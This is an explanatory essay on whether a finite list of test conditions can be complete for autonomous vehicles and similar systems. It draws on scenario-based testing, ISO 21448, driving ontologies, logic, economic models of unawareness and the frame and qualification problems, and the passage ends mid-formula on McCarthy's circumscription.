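# The open-world problem: can a finite list of test conditions be complete?

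## What a complete list of test conditions would be

The open-world problem in safety testing is the question of whether a finite list of test conditions can be complete for a machine that works in surroundings nobody controls. It arises for driverless cars, delivery robots, and autonomous ships and aircraft. Engineers call these cyber-physical systems because their software and physical equipment act on each other over time. Many now contain components that learned their behaviour from data instead of following a programmer's rules.

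Engineers test such systems against lists. They choose the attributes that seem to matter, such as road layout, weather and the kinds of other road users, give each attribute a handful of values, and try the combinations. A clean test record is a strong reason to think the system safe if the list is complete, but if no list can be complete, there may still be a large danger that nobody examined. Whether a list can be complete depends on which meaning of "complete" is used.

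### Scenario testing and falsification

Distance-based testing does not need a list of test conditions. A vehicle drives many kilometres in ordinary traffic while engineers count what goes wrong. For automated driving, the distance runs to billions of kilometres, according to Glasmacher, Weber and Eckstein (2024), in *Towards a Completeness Argumentation for Scenario Concepts*, and most of those kilometres are uneventful. Scenario-based testing skips the uneventful stretches and tests the vehicle in selected situations. *Literature Review on Maneuver-Based Scenario Description for Automated Driving Simulations* (2024) calls the choice of the scenario catalogue the key challenge of this method.

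A scenario is a course of events in a described setting. ISO 21448, a road vehicle safety standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022), formally defines it as a sequence of scenes connected by actions and events. A scene is a snapshot of the road, the weather, the moving objects and the relations among them. ISO adapted both definitions from *Defining and Substantiating the Terms Scene, Situation, and Scenario for Automated Driving* (Ulbrich, Menzel and colleagues, 2015). According to that paper, only a simulated scene can contain everything. Any representation of a real scene is incomplete, uncertain and tied to some observer's point of view, so a written scenario always leaves something out.

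The vocabulary for that selection is a scenario ontology, a finite set of classes (junction, pedestrian), attributes (rainfall, speed) and relations (approaches from the left), with rules for combining them. A dimension is one attribute that may vary between scenarios. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2020) describes how engineers get from an ontology to a test. They first write a "logical" scenario, a list of parameters with a range of values for each. With n parameters and ranges V₁ to Vₙ, the logical scenario spans the space V₁ × … × Vₙ. Picking one value per parameter gives a "concrete" scenario, a single point in that space. Engineers then add a pass/fail criterion, such as that the vehicle must stay a metre away from any pedestrian, and run the test in a simulator or on a track.

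Falsification replaces the fixed set of points with a search for a failing scenario. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) keeps the system and the simulated environment fixed and lets the searcher change only the disturbance, such as a pedestrian's path or the noise in a sensor. Given a safety property ψ, such as "no collision", the searcher looks for a disturbance d for which the simulated course of events sim(d) violates ψ. Random guessing takes too long when failures are rare, so the searcher scores each run by how near it came to failure. For collisions, a common score is the miss distance. If the car misses a pedestrian who steps out after 2 seconds by three metres, and one who steps out after 1.5 seconds by one metre, the searcher next tries an earlier step. *A Driver-Vehicle Model for ADS Scenario-based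 Testing* (2022) describes an evolutionary version, in which each generation of parameter values is more critical than the last.

A single counterexample shows that the system is unsafe in that scenario, but a search that finds none does not prove the system safe. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), which covers autonomous ships, states that falsification gives no formal proof of correctness.

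However long the search runs, it also stays within the space that somebody defined before the first run. More computing power only makes the search of that space denser. According to Neurohr and colleagues, such an optimisation can reveal a danger only if the chosen parameters influence the danger and the simulator computes its effect accurately. Suppose that a low sun blinds a vehicle's camera. If the scenario description has no parameter for the height of the sun, or the simulator does not model glare, no optimiser will find the failure.

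### A shuttle at a junction

In an invented example, a driverless shuttle carries passengers through the junctions of one town. Its operational design domain (ODD), the stated set of conditions under which its makers designed it to operate, is the town's junctions at any hour, with the shuttle travelling at up to 25 km/h. In ISO's table of automation levels, Levels 1 to 4 have a limited ODD, and only Level 5, full automation, has an unlimited one. The engineers choose five dimensions to divide the shuttle's ODD into things to test.

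| Dimension | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Road layout | crossroads with signals, crossroads without signals, T-junction, roundabout | 4 |
| Weather | dry, light rain, heavy rain, fog, snow | 5 |
| Light | day, dusk, night | 3 |
| Type of other road user | car, lorry, bus, motorcycle, bicycle, pedestrian | 6 |
| Speed band of the shuttle | 0–5, 5–10, 10–15, 15–20, 20–25 km/h | 5 |

The list has 4 × 5 × 3 × 6 × 5 = 1,800 entries. The engineers run one test for each entry, and the shuttle passes them all.

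Strictly, the test results establish only that the shuttle passed 1,800 runs. Each entry on the list stands for an endless number of concrete scenarios. "Crossroads with signals, dry, day, bicycle, 15–20 km/h" covers cyclists who wobble, cyclists who jump the light and cyclists in dark clothing against a dark hedge, but the test used only one of these scenarios. Neurohr and colleagues point out that reducing continuous ranges to a finite set of values always leaves gaps in which a safety violation can go undiscovered. Engineers usually bridge the gaps by assuming smoothness, meaning that a slight change in the scenario should cause only a slight change in the outcome. This assumption is reasonable for braking distance but much less so for learned perception, because Neurohr and colleagues also note that minor changes of input can make such algorithms misclassify what is in front of them.

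Even treated as a statistical sample, the 1,800 passes are limited evidence. If the engineers had drawn 1,800 situations at random from the shuttle's real operation, a shuttle that fails in one situation in a thousand would still have passed all of them about one time in six (0.999^1,800 ≈ 0.165). But the grid is not a random sample. It has exactly as many tests for snow at night as for dry daylight, whatever the climate, and none for a rider on a horse.

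A coverage figure doesn't help much either. Corso and colleagues ask "when is testing complete?" and answer that engineers use measures of coverage to decide when to stop, because the number of possible tests is infinite. One such measure is calculated from a grid over the space of disturbances, using the distance from each grid point to the nearest test. It reaches its maximum of 1 when there is a test at every grid point. The shuttle's tests also reach the maximum on a simple count of entries. But the tests and the grid come from the same five dimensions, so the score can't reflect anything those dimensions leave out. If the engineers add ten yes-or-no attributes (such as low sun, wet leaves, or a parked van that blocks the view), the list grows to 1,843,200 entries. Coverage by the same 1,800 tests then falls from 100% to at most 0.1%, though nothing about the shuttle or the town has changed.

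### Three meanings of "complete"

Let X be the set of all situations that the shuttle can meet within its ODD, where a situation is an actual course of events in all its detail. The description f maps each situation x to its entry on the list, f(x), if there is one. The function h gives the outcome, with h(x) = 1 if this particular shuttle, with its present sensors and software, is safe in x, and h(x) = 0 if it is not. Where chance plays a part, "safe" can mean that the probability of harm in x stays below some fixed value. The terms "exhaustive", "safety-sufficient" and "risk-bounded" below are working labels, not standard terms in the field. Glasmacher and colleagues, for instance, use "completeness" for a yes-or-no property of a catalogue and "coverage" for a measurable share.

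A list is *exhaustive* if f(x) exists for every x in X, meaning that everything that can happen falls under some entry. The shuttle's list is not exhaustive, because it has no entry for a horse. It is exhaustive along one dimension, speed, provided that the shuttle cannot exceed 25 km/h.

A list is *safety-sufficient* if f(x) = f(y) implies h(x) = h(y). Two situations with the same description may differ in other ways, but the shuttle must be safe in both or unsafe in both. Suppose the shuttle brakes for a cyclist who crosses on a dry day with the low sun behind the shuttle, but not for one who crosses on an equally dry day with the low sun in the camera. Both situations have the same entry on the list, so the list is not safety-sufficient.

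Whether a list is safety-sufficient depends on the system being tested. Glasmacher and colleagues observe that a radar cannot detect colour, so a catalogue for a function that relies on radar can leave out the colours of objects. For a shuttle that steers by camera, the same omission could make the catalogue insufficient. ISO gives the example of an automatic emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign on a highway for a vehicle ahead and brakes. A list without road signs is not safety-sufficient for that system, but it might be for a competitor's system that can tell signs from cars. A software update can also make a list insufficient, because it replaces h while the list stays the same, and a description that was detailed enough before the update may be too coarse after it.

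Engineers need a list with both properties to infer from their tests that the shuttle is safe everywhere in its ODD. Because the list is exhaustive, any situation x in the ODD falls under some entry. The engineers tested a situation y under that entry, and the shuttle was safe, so h(y) = 1. Because the list is safety-sufficient, h(x) = h(y) = 1. So 1,800 passes would show that the shuttle is safe in every situation within its ODD, including the infinitely many that nobody tried.

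A list is *risk-bounded* if the expected harm from everything it omits can be shown to be below a stated limit. Let O be the set of situations that the list omits, either because they have no entry or because their entry leaves out the feature that makes the shuttle fail. Let p(x) be how often situation x occurs per hour of operation and c(x) the average harm when it does. The condition is that the sum of p(x) · c(x) over all x in O is less than a limit ε. This weaker condition lets the engineers leave out horses if horses are rare enough in the town and the shuttle does little damage when it meets one. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) separates the "microscopic" risk in a single scenario from the "macroscopic" risk that a system poses on average, such as its rate of fatal accidents. The condition limits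 only macroscopic risk, so it allows near-certain disaster in some very rare scenario.

The weaker demand is also hard to meet, because someone has to estimate p and c for situations that nobody has described. *Towards a Quantitative SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, 2023) proposes calculating the probability of a harm as a sum over the conditions that can trigger dangerous behaviour. Each term is the probability of a condition multiplied by the probabilities of the steps that lead from it to the harm. The method is sound for listed conditions, but the sum omits the terms for unlisted ones and so comes out too low by an unknown amount. A bound on the omissions therefore has to come from something other than a sum over known conditions.

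### The "anything else" entry

One extra entry can make any list exhaustive, in any field. The engineers add entry number 1,801, "anything else", and define it as whatever does not fall under the first 1,800. Now f(x) exists for every x. The list covers horses, ladders that fall off vans, burst water mains and whatever people will be riding in 2040.

The new entry does nothing for safety. To test it, the engineers must pick a situation that belongs to it. Suppose they pick a horse and the shuttle stops. That gives no reason to think it will stop for the ladder, since the horse and the ladder share an entry only because neither has its own. Equal f is therefore no reason to expect equal h here. Glasmacher and colleagues guard against this in their catalogue by requiring a positive definition for each category. They write that a division into vehicles and non-vehicles would not be enough unless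 someone can prove it sufficient for the system in question, which amounts to requiring safety-sufficiency.

A second trivial list has two entries, "situations in which the shuttle is safe" and "situations in which it is not". It is finite, exhaustive and safety-sufficient by definition, but it is useless because one must already know how the shuttle behaves in a situation to sort it under the right entry. So a finite list with both properties exists mathematically, but engineers need one whose entries they can recognise *before* they know the outcome, and which still separates safe from unsafe. The real disagreement is over whether anyone can write such a list for a town junction and, if not, whether anyone can quantify what an incomplete list leaves out.

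### The four areas of ISO 21448

The car industry has official terms for part of this. ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which means the absence of unreasonable risk from shortcomings in what the engineers specified or in what the technology can do. The standard calls these shortcomings functional insufficiencies. A separate standard, ISO 26262, covers broken hardware and software bugs. Putze gives the example of an automated car following a truck with plates of ice on its roof. The car does not recognise the load and keeps its usual distance, and the ice falls. Every component worked as its designers intended. The ice on the truck is the triggering condition, the standard's term for the specific condition in a scenario that sets off hazardous behaviour in a system without a fault. The specification can also be incomplete. ISO mentions an uncommon road sign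 that the system cannot handle because nobody included it.

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios into four areas by whether they are safe and whether they are known. Area 1 holds the known safe scenarios, area 2 the known unsafe ones, area 3 the unknown unsafe ones and area 4 the unknown safe ones. The aim is to shrink area 3. A scenario typically leaves area 3 in two steps, and *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) shows both. AI agents generate spatial layouts for a simulator, with features such as clutter, hidden objects and narrow passages. When a layout makes the navigation software violate its safety limits, the engineers have found an area 3 scenario, which moves it to area 2. They then change the system until the risk in that layout is acceptable, which moves the scenario to area 1. This search can find only unknown scenarios that the simulator can represent.

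As Betschinske and colleagues summarise the ISO standard, developers must show that the residual risk from unknown hazardous scenarios meets acceptance criteria that they set beforehand. They do not have to empty area 3. In the terms used above, the standard requires a risk-bounded list, and a later decision to release the vehicle rests partly on it. However, developers do not know how large area 3 is, and finding a scenario in it gives them no direct count of those that remain. A month without discoveries may mean that the area is nearly empty, or that the engineers keep searching along the same five dimensions.

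The areas classify scenarios, and a single entry on the shuttle's test list can cover scenarios from more than one area. The entry for a bicycle on a dry day includes both a cyclist the shuttle detects and a cyclist it fails to detect in the glare, so part of the entry lies in area 1 and part in area 3. The shuttle's makers would naturally overlook this and put all 1,800 entries in area 1, since they tested every one and saw no failure.

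## Conditions for which the ontology has no words

The engineers can easily repair a list that leaves out glare. Everybody knows about low sun, and a sixth dimension with two values would separate the cyclist the shuttle detects from the one it misses. The repair is much harder when nobody on the team has thought of the missing condition.

Papers on driving ontologies often discuss this difficulty under the name "open-world assumption", a rule from database theory and logic about what to conclude when a fact is absent. The rule is useful, but it addresses missing facts rather than missing terms.

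### Two rules for missing facts

A passenger who finds no 14:10 train in the timetable concludes that none leaves then, but a doctor who finds no mention of penicillin in a patient's file should not conclude that the patient tolerates it. Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, distinguished these two rules. Under the closed-world assumption, a statement counts as false if it cannot be proved from the database. Under the open-world assumption, a statement that can be neither proved nor disproved from the database stays unknown.

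Suppose the shuttle keeps a small database about the junction ahead. The database holds a record of a waiting car and a rule that no lorry can enter, because the street is too narrow.

| Query about the junction | What the database holds | Closed-world answer | Open-world answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a car? | A record of a car | Yes | Yes |
| Is there a lorry? | A rule that excludes lorries | No | No |
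| Is there a cyclist? | Nothing either way | No | Unknown |

If the camera has missed a cyclist, the closed-world answer is wrong, and a shuttle that relied on it might turn across the cyclist's path. The open-world answer is right and would justify slowing down. But a shuttle that never treats a missing record as a "no" can hardly ever establish that a junction is clear, so at some point its designers have to declare the database complete and let the shuttle drive.

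The closed-world rule can also contradict the database. Suppose the database records, from sensor data, that a cyclist or a pedestrian is behind a parked van, but not which. Neither "cyclist" nor "pedestrian" can be proved, so the rule makes both false, which contradicts the record that one of them is there. Reiter showed that this cannot happen in Horn databases, which contain no either-or statements of this kind.

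Many driving ontologies use the Web Ontology Language (OWL), which builds on description logics, a family of formal languages for classes, relations and individual things. *Ontology based Scene Creation for the Development of Automated Vehicles* (Bagschik, Menzel and Maurer, 2017) divides such an ontology into a terminological box, which holds statements about general concepts, such as "every bicycle is a vehicle", and an assertional box, which holds facts about particular things in a scene. A program called a reasoner derives further statements from both.

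Description logics follow the open-world rule. *Using Ontologies for the Formalization and Recognition of Criticality for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the rule's value with people in carnival costumes, whose unusual shapes a learned detector may fail to recognise. The reasoner then cannot derive that a traffic participant is in the scene, but it also does not derive that nobody is there.

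### An unknown fact and a missing word

In the carnival example, the ontology already has the relevant class, "traffic participant", and the open question is whether the scene contains one. For a horse at the shuttle's junction, the class itself is missing. The list has six types of road user and none for horses, so nobody can write the query "is there a horse?" in its vocabulary. The open-world rule allows for something else at the junction that belongs to none of the six types, but it provides no property that distinguishes a horse from a fallen ladder.

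Westhofen and colleagues define a vocabulary as three sets of names, for relations, classes and individuals. The open-world assumption leaves open which statements in that vocabulary are true, but it doesn't cover statements that need a name outside the vocabulary. It also doesn't cover missing properties of things the ontology does name. For example, the ontology may have a name for a cyclist but none for the glare around the cyclist.

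Every finite vocabulary is vulnerable to this problem. In the argument below, f is the description of a situation and h is its outcome, as before. A predicate is a property or relation that a situation either has or lacks.

1. Take any finite list of predicates, P₁ to Pₙ. The description f(x) records which of them hold in situation x.
2. Some possible situations x and y have the same description but differ in a property Q that is not on the list.
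3. Logic does not forbid a system whose safety depends on Q. For such a system, h(x) = 1 and h(y) = 0.
4. So f(x) = f(y) while h(x) ≠ h(y), and the list is not safety-sufficient for that system.
5. Adding Q produces a longer list, which is still finite, and the argument starts again.

Counting supports the second step. Twenty yes-or-no predicates allow at most 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 descriptions, while the height of the sun alone can take infinitely many values, so different situations must share a description. Counting is not enough for vocabularies with exact numbers, because these allow infinitely many descriptions. For first-order logic, which includes the core of OWL, the logician Evert Beth proved in 1953 that a theory has two models that agree on all the listed predicates but differ on Q exactly when Q cannot be defined from those predicates. An ontology that has "human", "horse" and "rides"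 can therefore describe a rider on a horse. If fundamental physics fixes everything that happens, its short vocabulary, with exact values, would leave nothing out, but a test list in that vocabulary would have infinitely many entries.

Logic alone never guarantees that a list is safety-sufficient, because for every finite list there is some conceivable system for which it is not sufficient. But no single system makes every list insufficient, as the two-entry list "safe" and "not safe" shows. The town's shuttle is one particular system, and its safety probably depends on far fewer things than is logically possible.

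The argument also does not show that the troublesome pairs are common or harmful. Two situations with the same description can differ in the colour of the passengers' clothes, but an unlisted property matters only if the outcome depends on it. Finding out whether it does takes knowledge of sensors, software and traffic.

The shuttle's software receives only digital sensor readings, and the number of possible readings is finite. A greyscale image with a million pixels and 256 levels of brightness can take 256^1,000,000 forms, a number with about 2.4 million digits, but a list of all possible image sequences of a given length would still be finite. Such a list might determine every command the software issues. It would not determine whether the shuttle is safe, because the same images can come before different outcomes, as when black ice looks just like a wet road.

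### How builders of driving ontologies judge completeness

Bagschik and colleagues observe that nobody can guarantee that a scenario catalogue written by experts contains every possible combination. They therefore put the relevant knowledge into an ontology and let a program generate the combinations. Their ontology describes German motorways with 284 classes, 762 logical axioms and 75 rules, and takes much of its content from the official guidelines for road construction. The program produced 652 different road layouts without vehicles, and 1,016 scenes for a single three-lane layout with three vehicles in good weather.

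The catalogue therefore contains every combination that the model's elements and rules allow. Omissions are also easier to look for, since a reviewer can read a few hundred classes more easily than many thousands of scenes. But such a generator in effect makes a closed-world assumption. Anything missing from the terminological box appears in no scene, and no scene is marked "unknown".

Bagschik and colleagues report gaps of this kind in their own program. It places vehicles at a fixed number of positions per lane and ignores their dimensions, so it cannot produce two motorcycles riding beside one truck. An ontology can include motorcycles and trucks and still lack the spatial relation that this scene requires. The program also misses roads that deviate from the construction guidelines, which they state only real-world data can reveal. Rules that exclude absurd scenes can exclude real ones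 too. Cui, Dicheva and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Scenario-based Testing for Automated Driving Systems*, use more than 200 constraints, one of which forbids pedestrian crossing markings on a highway. This constraint removes many pointless tests, but it also excludes any highway where a road crew left old crossing markings in place.

**Searching for missing words by their effects.** Westhofen and colleagues have the most developed answer to the missing-word problem. They aim to justify every concept in their urban traffic ontology by a "criticality phenomenon", a factor or combination of factors associated with increased risk for the people involved, such as an occluded pedestrian. Their working catalogue describes about 300 such phenomena in ordinary language.

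To find phenomena missing from the catalogue, analysts measure danger directly. They compute quantities such as the time to collision or the braking a driver would need, and use them to pick out near-misses in recorded traffic. If no listed phenomenon explains a near-miss, the analysts look for a new phenomenon and add it to the catalogue. The catalogue approaches completeness as unexplained near-misses become less frequent. The method is attractive because nobody has to name a missing condition in advance; analysts can detect it by its effects.

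Westhofen and colleagues state that the argument assumes that there are finitely many criticality phenomena and that their traces are recognisable in data. They justify both assumptions by comparison with human driving skills. However, a finite number may still be too large to work through. The second assumption is more doubtful, because the analysis deliberately looks for factors that are dangerous whatever the design of the automated system. Recordings of human drivers can show that parked vans are dangerous, but are unlikely to show that low sun blinds a particular model of camera, since a human driver who shades her eyes produces no near-miss. A catalogue built from human traffic could therefore be finished and still be insufficient for the shuttle.

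In practice, a near-miss may too easily count as "explained". In 16 recorded scenarios from four intersections in Aachen, about three minutes of traffic in all, the reasoner found 114,922 instances of criticality phenomena, or 628 per scene. Most were hidden lane markings and other occluded infrastructure. With so many listed factors present all the time, an analyst can find one at almost any near-miss, and a true cause missing from the list may go unnoticed. The paper raises the question of whether its formal definitions are specific enough. Only 16 of the roughly 300 phenomena had been formalised at that point, so the trial tested whether the recognition works, not whether the catalogue is nearly complete.

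The same paper expresses the completeness of a list as a logical query about whether every scenario falls under at least one of the classes S₁ to Sₙ. Its example is whether "right turn" and "left turn" together cover all scenarios. The evaluation leaves this query to future work, but the open-world rule limits what an answer could show. The reasoner returns "yes" only if the axioms rule out any scenario outside all the classes. Otherwise, the result is that coverage does not follow. If an engineer adds an axiom that every scenario is a left or a right turn, the reasoner returns "yes", but only because the engineer has assumed it. The check is still useful because it catches the omission of driving straight on if the ontology has a word for that. A "yes" would mean that the list is exhaustive, but not that it is sufficient for safety.

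**Catch-all classes.** *One Ontology to Rule Them All* (Bogdoll, Guneshka and Zöllner, 2022) takes the opposite approach, with a "master ontology" for rare and dangerous situations, known as corner cases. A designer can use its 100 classes to build a scenario and run it in a simulator. The ontology is meant to describe "arbitrary" objects, which means, following an open-world assumption, that an object can be included without changing any class or property. The designer puts the new object into a class called Misc and links it to a three-dimensional model. This requirement is sensible for software, but it differs from Reiter's rule about unproven statements.

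The simulation can include a horse under Misc, but only once somebody has thought of one. Like the "anything else" entry on the shuttle's list, Misc gives no reason to expect a test result for one member to hold for another.

The evaluation shows the same pattern. Bogdoll and colleagues built ten scenarios that together cover every category of a published corner-case taxonomy. One category is the "single-point anomaly". Guneshka (2022), in *Ontology-based corner case scenario simulation for autonomous driving*, the thesis behind the master ontology, quotes its definition as "an unknown object". The demonstration covers this category with a vending machine that falls onto the road, which leaves unknown objects other than vending machines untested. Bogdoll and colleagues write that future scenarios might require changes to the master ontology, and that they could demonstrate it only with objects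 already in the simulator.

Comparing an ontology with others may reveal what it lacks. In *A Comprehensive Review on Ontologies for Scenario-based Testing*, Zipfl, Koch and Zöllner (2023) checked 19 ontologies against a table of categories such as road geometry, traffic rules and signs. None covers every category. Only four cover the condition of the road surface, and seven cover the environment, which includes weather. The ontology of Westhofen and colleagues comes closest, lacking only road condition.

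Some of these omissions are deliberate. Zipfl and colleagues describe one ontology that reduces the road surface to values such as dry, slippery and icy, because the algorithms that combine the values need a small number of them. They also found hardly any driving ontology that works at the level of detailed physical properties, where one would expect to find glare and reflection. A comparison like this can reveal words that one team has and another lacks, but not a condition that all 19 teams overlooked.

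Cui and colleagues write that, under the open-world assumption, nobody can claim that an ontology is complete while there is no baseline to compare it with. The missing baseline is the main obstacle, and the open-world assumption adds little to it. Under the closed-world rule, every unproven statement would count as false, but there would still be no reason to think that the vocabulary is sufficient.

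They had no baseline, so they used ISO 34504, a 2024 standard for categorising test scenarios. They extracted 495 concepts from it with ChatGPT, had two people check the result, and compared numerical representations of meaning to measure how similar each concept was to the names in three ontologies. At their similarity threshold, 10 concepts matched the ontology of Westhofen and colleagues, 51 matched an industry ontology called OpenXOntology, and 39 matched their own. Even the best result covers only about 10% of the extracted concepts. The method may account for part of the shortfall, since two teams can give the same thing names whose similarity falls below the threshold. And a perfect score would show only that an ontology is as complete as the standard, which is itself a finite list that a committee wrote.

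### Unawareness in economic theory

Economists have met a different form of the same problem. Their standard model of a person with incomplete information starts from a set of states, each of which settles every relevant question. An event is a set of states, such as all those in which it rains. The person knows an event if it holds in every state she considers possible. This model represents uncertainty well, but it is less clear that it can represent someone who has never thought of an event.

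Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini showed in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (1998) that a standard state-space model cannot represent unawareness, given three modest axioms about what being unaware means. Let E be the event that a ladder falls off a van at the junction, and suppose the shuttle's engineers are unaware of E.

- *Plausibility*: if they are unaware of E, then they do not know E, and they do not know that they do not know it.
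- *KU introspection*: they never know that they are unaware of E in particular. They may well suspect that they have overlooked something, but they cannot say "we have never thought of ladders".
- *AU introspection*: if they are unaware of E, then they are also unaware of being unaware of E.

To prove this, let U be the event "the engineers are unaware of E", and suppose that U holds in some state. By AU introspection, they are then unaware of U. Plausibility implies that they do not know that they do not know U. But by KU introspection, there is no state in which they know U, so "they do not know U" is true in every state. The standard model normally assumes that people know whatever is true in every state, so the engineers must know that they do not know U, which is a contradiction. Therefore, there is no event of which the engineers are unaware.

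Dropping the assumption that people know whatever is true in every state is not enough to fix the model. If the engineers still know everything that follows from what they know, then being unaware of a single event means they know nothing at all. Whatever is true in every state follows from any piece of knowledge, so if the engineers knew anything, they would also know this, and the contradiction would return.

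The result matters for how engineers represent their own ignorance. A team that assigns probabilities to the 1,800 entries, however cautiously, models uncertainty about which of them will occur, but does not model the ladder. Similarly, the open-world rule marks a cyclist as unknown but has no mark for a horse. The theorem does not show that any actual team has overlooked anything. It concerns one type of model, though other types can represent unawareness. In *Interactive Unawareness* (2006), Aviad Heifetz, Martin Meier and Burkhard Schipper use several sets of states, some with richer vocabularies than others, and place a person in one of the poorer ones. The theorist who builds such a model can see the richer sets, but the shuttle's engineers cannot see what their own vocabulary leaves out.

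### Revising probabilities after a discovery

Eventually someone sees a ladder fall, and the engineers have to revise their probabilities. Bayes' rule, the usual method, removes the states that the evidence has ruled out and rescales the rest. It can only narrow the original set of possibilities, so it doesn't work here, because the falling ladder was not in that set and had no prior probability to rescale.

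Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for such cases in *"Reverse Bayesianism": A Choice-Based Theory of Growing Awareness* (2013). They derived it from axioms about how people choose between bets before and after a discovery. If A and B are events that the person already knew of, P is the old probability and P′ the new one, the rule demands

P′(A) / P′(B) = P(A) / P(B).

Suppose the engineers believe that the next thing to block the shuttle's path will be a cyclist with probability 0.6, a pedestrian with probability 0.3 or a car with probability 0.1. Then they learn of small delivery robots and assign them 0.1. The old possibilities share the remaining 0.9 in the same proportions as before, which gives 0.54, 0.27 and 0.09. If the discovery instead splits "cyclist" into "cyclist in glare" and "cyclist without glare", the combined probability of the two keeps the same ratio to the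 other probabilities. The rule does not determine the 0.1 for robots. Estimating the probability of types that nobody has yet seen requires other methods.

Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argue in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (2021) that the ratios should sometimes change. In one of their examples, a man sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late. He thinks the two are much more likely to be having an affair than to be just good friends. Then somebody suggests a possibility he had not considered, that they might be planning him a surprise party. This rightly makes him think an affair less likely relative to friendship, although both possibilities were on his original list.

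The same can happen to the engineers. Suppose the shuttle has braked for no visible reason on several sunny evenings, and they think a camera fault is three times as likely as a brake fault. Once someone thinks of glare as an explanation, the sunny evenings no longer point to a camera fault. The ratio between the two old explanations should then fall, but reverse Bayesianism keeps it at three to one.

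Anna Mahtani raises a more formal difficulty in *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes* (2021), which also applies to the junction. Suppose the engineers assign a probability of 0.5 each to a car and a cyclist, and believe that only cyclists use the cycle lane. "Cyclist" and "user of the cycle lane" then have the same probability. Now they learn of electric scooters, which also use the lane, and give them 0.1. If the ratio of cars to cyclists stays at one to one, each gets 0.45, and users of the cycle lane get 0.55. If the ratio of cars to users of the cycle lane stays the same instead, cars keep 0.5 and cyclists drop to 0.4. The rule cannot preserve both ratios. A defender can reply that it applies only to the most basic possibilities, not to every description of them. But then the engineers must decide whether "cyclist" or "user of the cycle lane" was the basic one, and they made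 their list before they had any reason to distinguish the two.

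## Deciding which conditions matter: the frame and qualification problems

Engineers who can name a condition must still decide whether to test it. The shuttle's engineers leave the day of the week, the colour of the bus shelter and the price of diesel off their list because they believe none of them affects whether the shuttle stops for a cyclist. Every list depends on an unlimited number of such judgments, so a team that had to write down and defend each one would never finish.

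In the 1960s, researchers trying to give computer programs common sense ran into the same difficulty in two forms. The frame problem is how to state what an action leaves unchanged, and the qualification problem is how to state what might stop an action from working.

### What an action leaves unchanged

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the frame problem in 1969. The problem is how to state the effects of actions in formal logic without also stating all the obvious things that the actions do not affect. Murray Shanahan's *The Frame Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a program with two rules: painting an object gives it a new colour, and moving an object gives it a new position. The program paints a red object blue and then moves it from the house to the garden. It can prove that the object is in the garden, but it can't prove that the object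 is blue, because neither rule excludes the possibility that moving an object changes its colour.

The obvious fix is to add "frame axioms", such as the rules that moving an object doesn't change its colour and painting it doesn't change its position. But because most actions don't change most properties, the number of axioms needed grows with the number of actions times the number of properties.

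*Actions*, a set of lecture slides by Brachman and Levesque (2005), estimates that describing what actions leave unchanged takes about 2 × A × F statements for A actions and F changeable properties. Each combination of action and property needs two statements, one for a true property staying true and one for a false property staying false. One example in the slides has a robot with three actions (pick up an object, put it on the table, put it on the floor) and three properties (the robot is holding the object, the object is on the table, the object is on the floor), which makes about 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 statements. With 100 actions and 1,000 properties, there would be about 200,000.

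Reiter, who also formulated the closed-world assumption, found a much shorter way to write all this. His method gives each property a single rule, called a successor-state axiom, that covers every action at once. Let H(x) mean that the robot holds object x before an action a, and H′(x) that it holds x afterwards. The rule is

H′(x) ↔ (a picks up x) ∨ [H(x) ∧ ¬(a puts x on the table or the floor)].

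In words, the robot holds the object after an action if and only if the action was picking it up, or the robot already held it and the action was not putting it down. Opening a door and switching on a light need no rules of their own, because they are neither picking up nor putting down. The robot now needs three successor-state axioms and three rules about when each action is possible, plus some bookkeeping to say that differently named actions are different. In the larger case, 1,100 rules do the work of 200,000. (A program still has to carry every unchanged fact forward as it computes, a separate difficulty that Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, calls the inferential frame problem.)

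The saving depends on a completeness assumption, because the "if and only if" holds only if the designer has listed every way in which the property can change. *Explanation Closure, Action Closure* illustrates Reiter's method with a wall that changes colour if and only if someone paints or wallpapers it. This rule is false if the wall can also fade in the sun. The robot's rule likewise omits the case where a person snatches the object out of its gripper. Brachman and Levesque list among the formalism's limitations that it allows no hidden outside actions or "unnamed events". If the shuttle used such a rule for "the path ahead is clear", and the rule listed only cars, cyclists and pedestrians entering the path, the shuttle could prove that the path was still clear just after a ladder had fallen onto it.

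Successor-state axioms therefore compress what the designer knows, but they don't supply a cause that the designer has overlooked. The shuttle's test list has a similar limitation. Its five dimensions imply that the outcome depends only on road layout, weather, light, type of road user and speed. This excludes an unlimited number of other factors very concisely, but it provides no evidence that those factors have no effect.

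### Exceptions with no natural end

The qualification problem is the difficulty of listing every condition an action needs to succeed. In *Circumscription* (1980), McCarthy gives the example of crossing a river in a rowboat. The oars and rowlocks must be present and unbroken, and they must fit each other. Adding more conditions can make the rule almost impossible to apply, and people will still be able to think of others it leaves out.

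McCarthy illustrates the problem with an old puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat for two, without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries on either bank. A solver proposes walking half a mile upstream and crossing by a bridge, which the puzzle neither mentions nor excludes. When the questioner rules out bridges, the solver suggests a helicopter. When told the intended solution, he objects that the boat might leak, and then that a sea monster might swallow it. The questioner can rule out each possibility once the solver raises it, but no finite list of exclusions would cover everything he could raise.

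Circumscription, McCarthy's remedy, is a formal way of assuming that the known exceptions are the only ones. The general rule becomes "the boat can cross the river unless something prevents it", where the somethings are a category of things like any other. The reasoner then takes this category to be as small as the facts allow. For a predicate P and a statement A(P) of what is known about it, circumscription adds, for every candidate predicate Φ,

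[A(Φ) ∧ ∀x (Φ(x) → P(x))] → ∀x (P(x) → Φ(x)).

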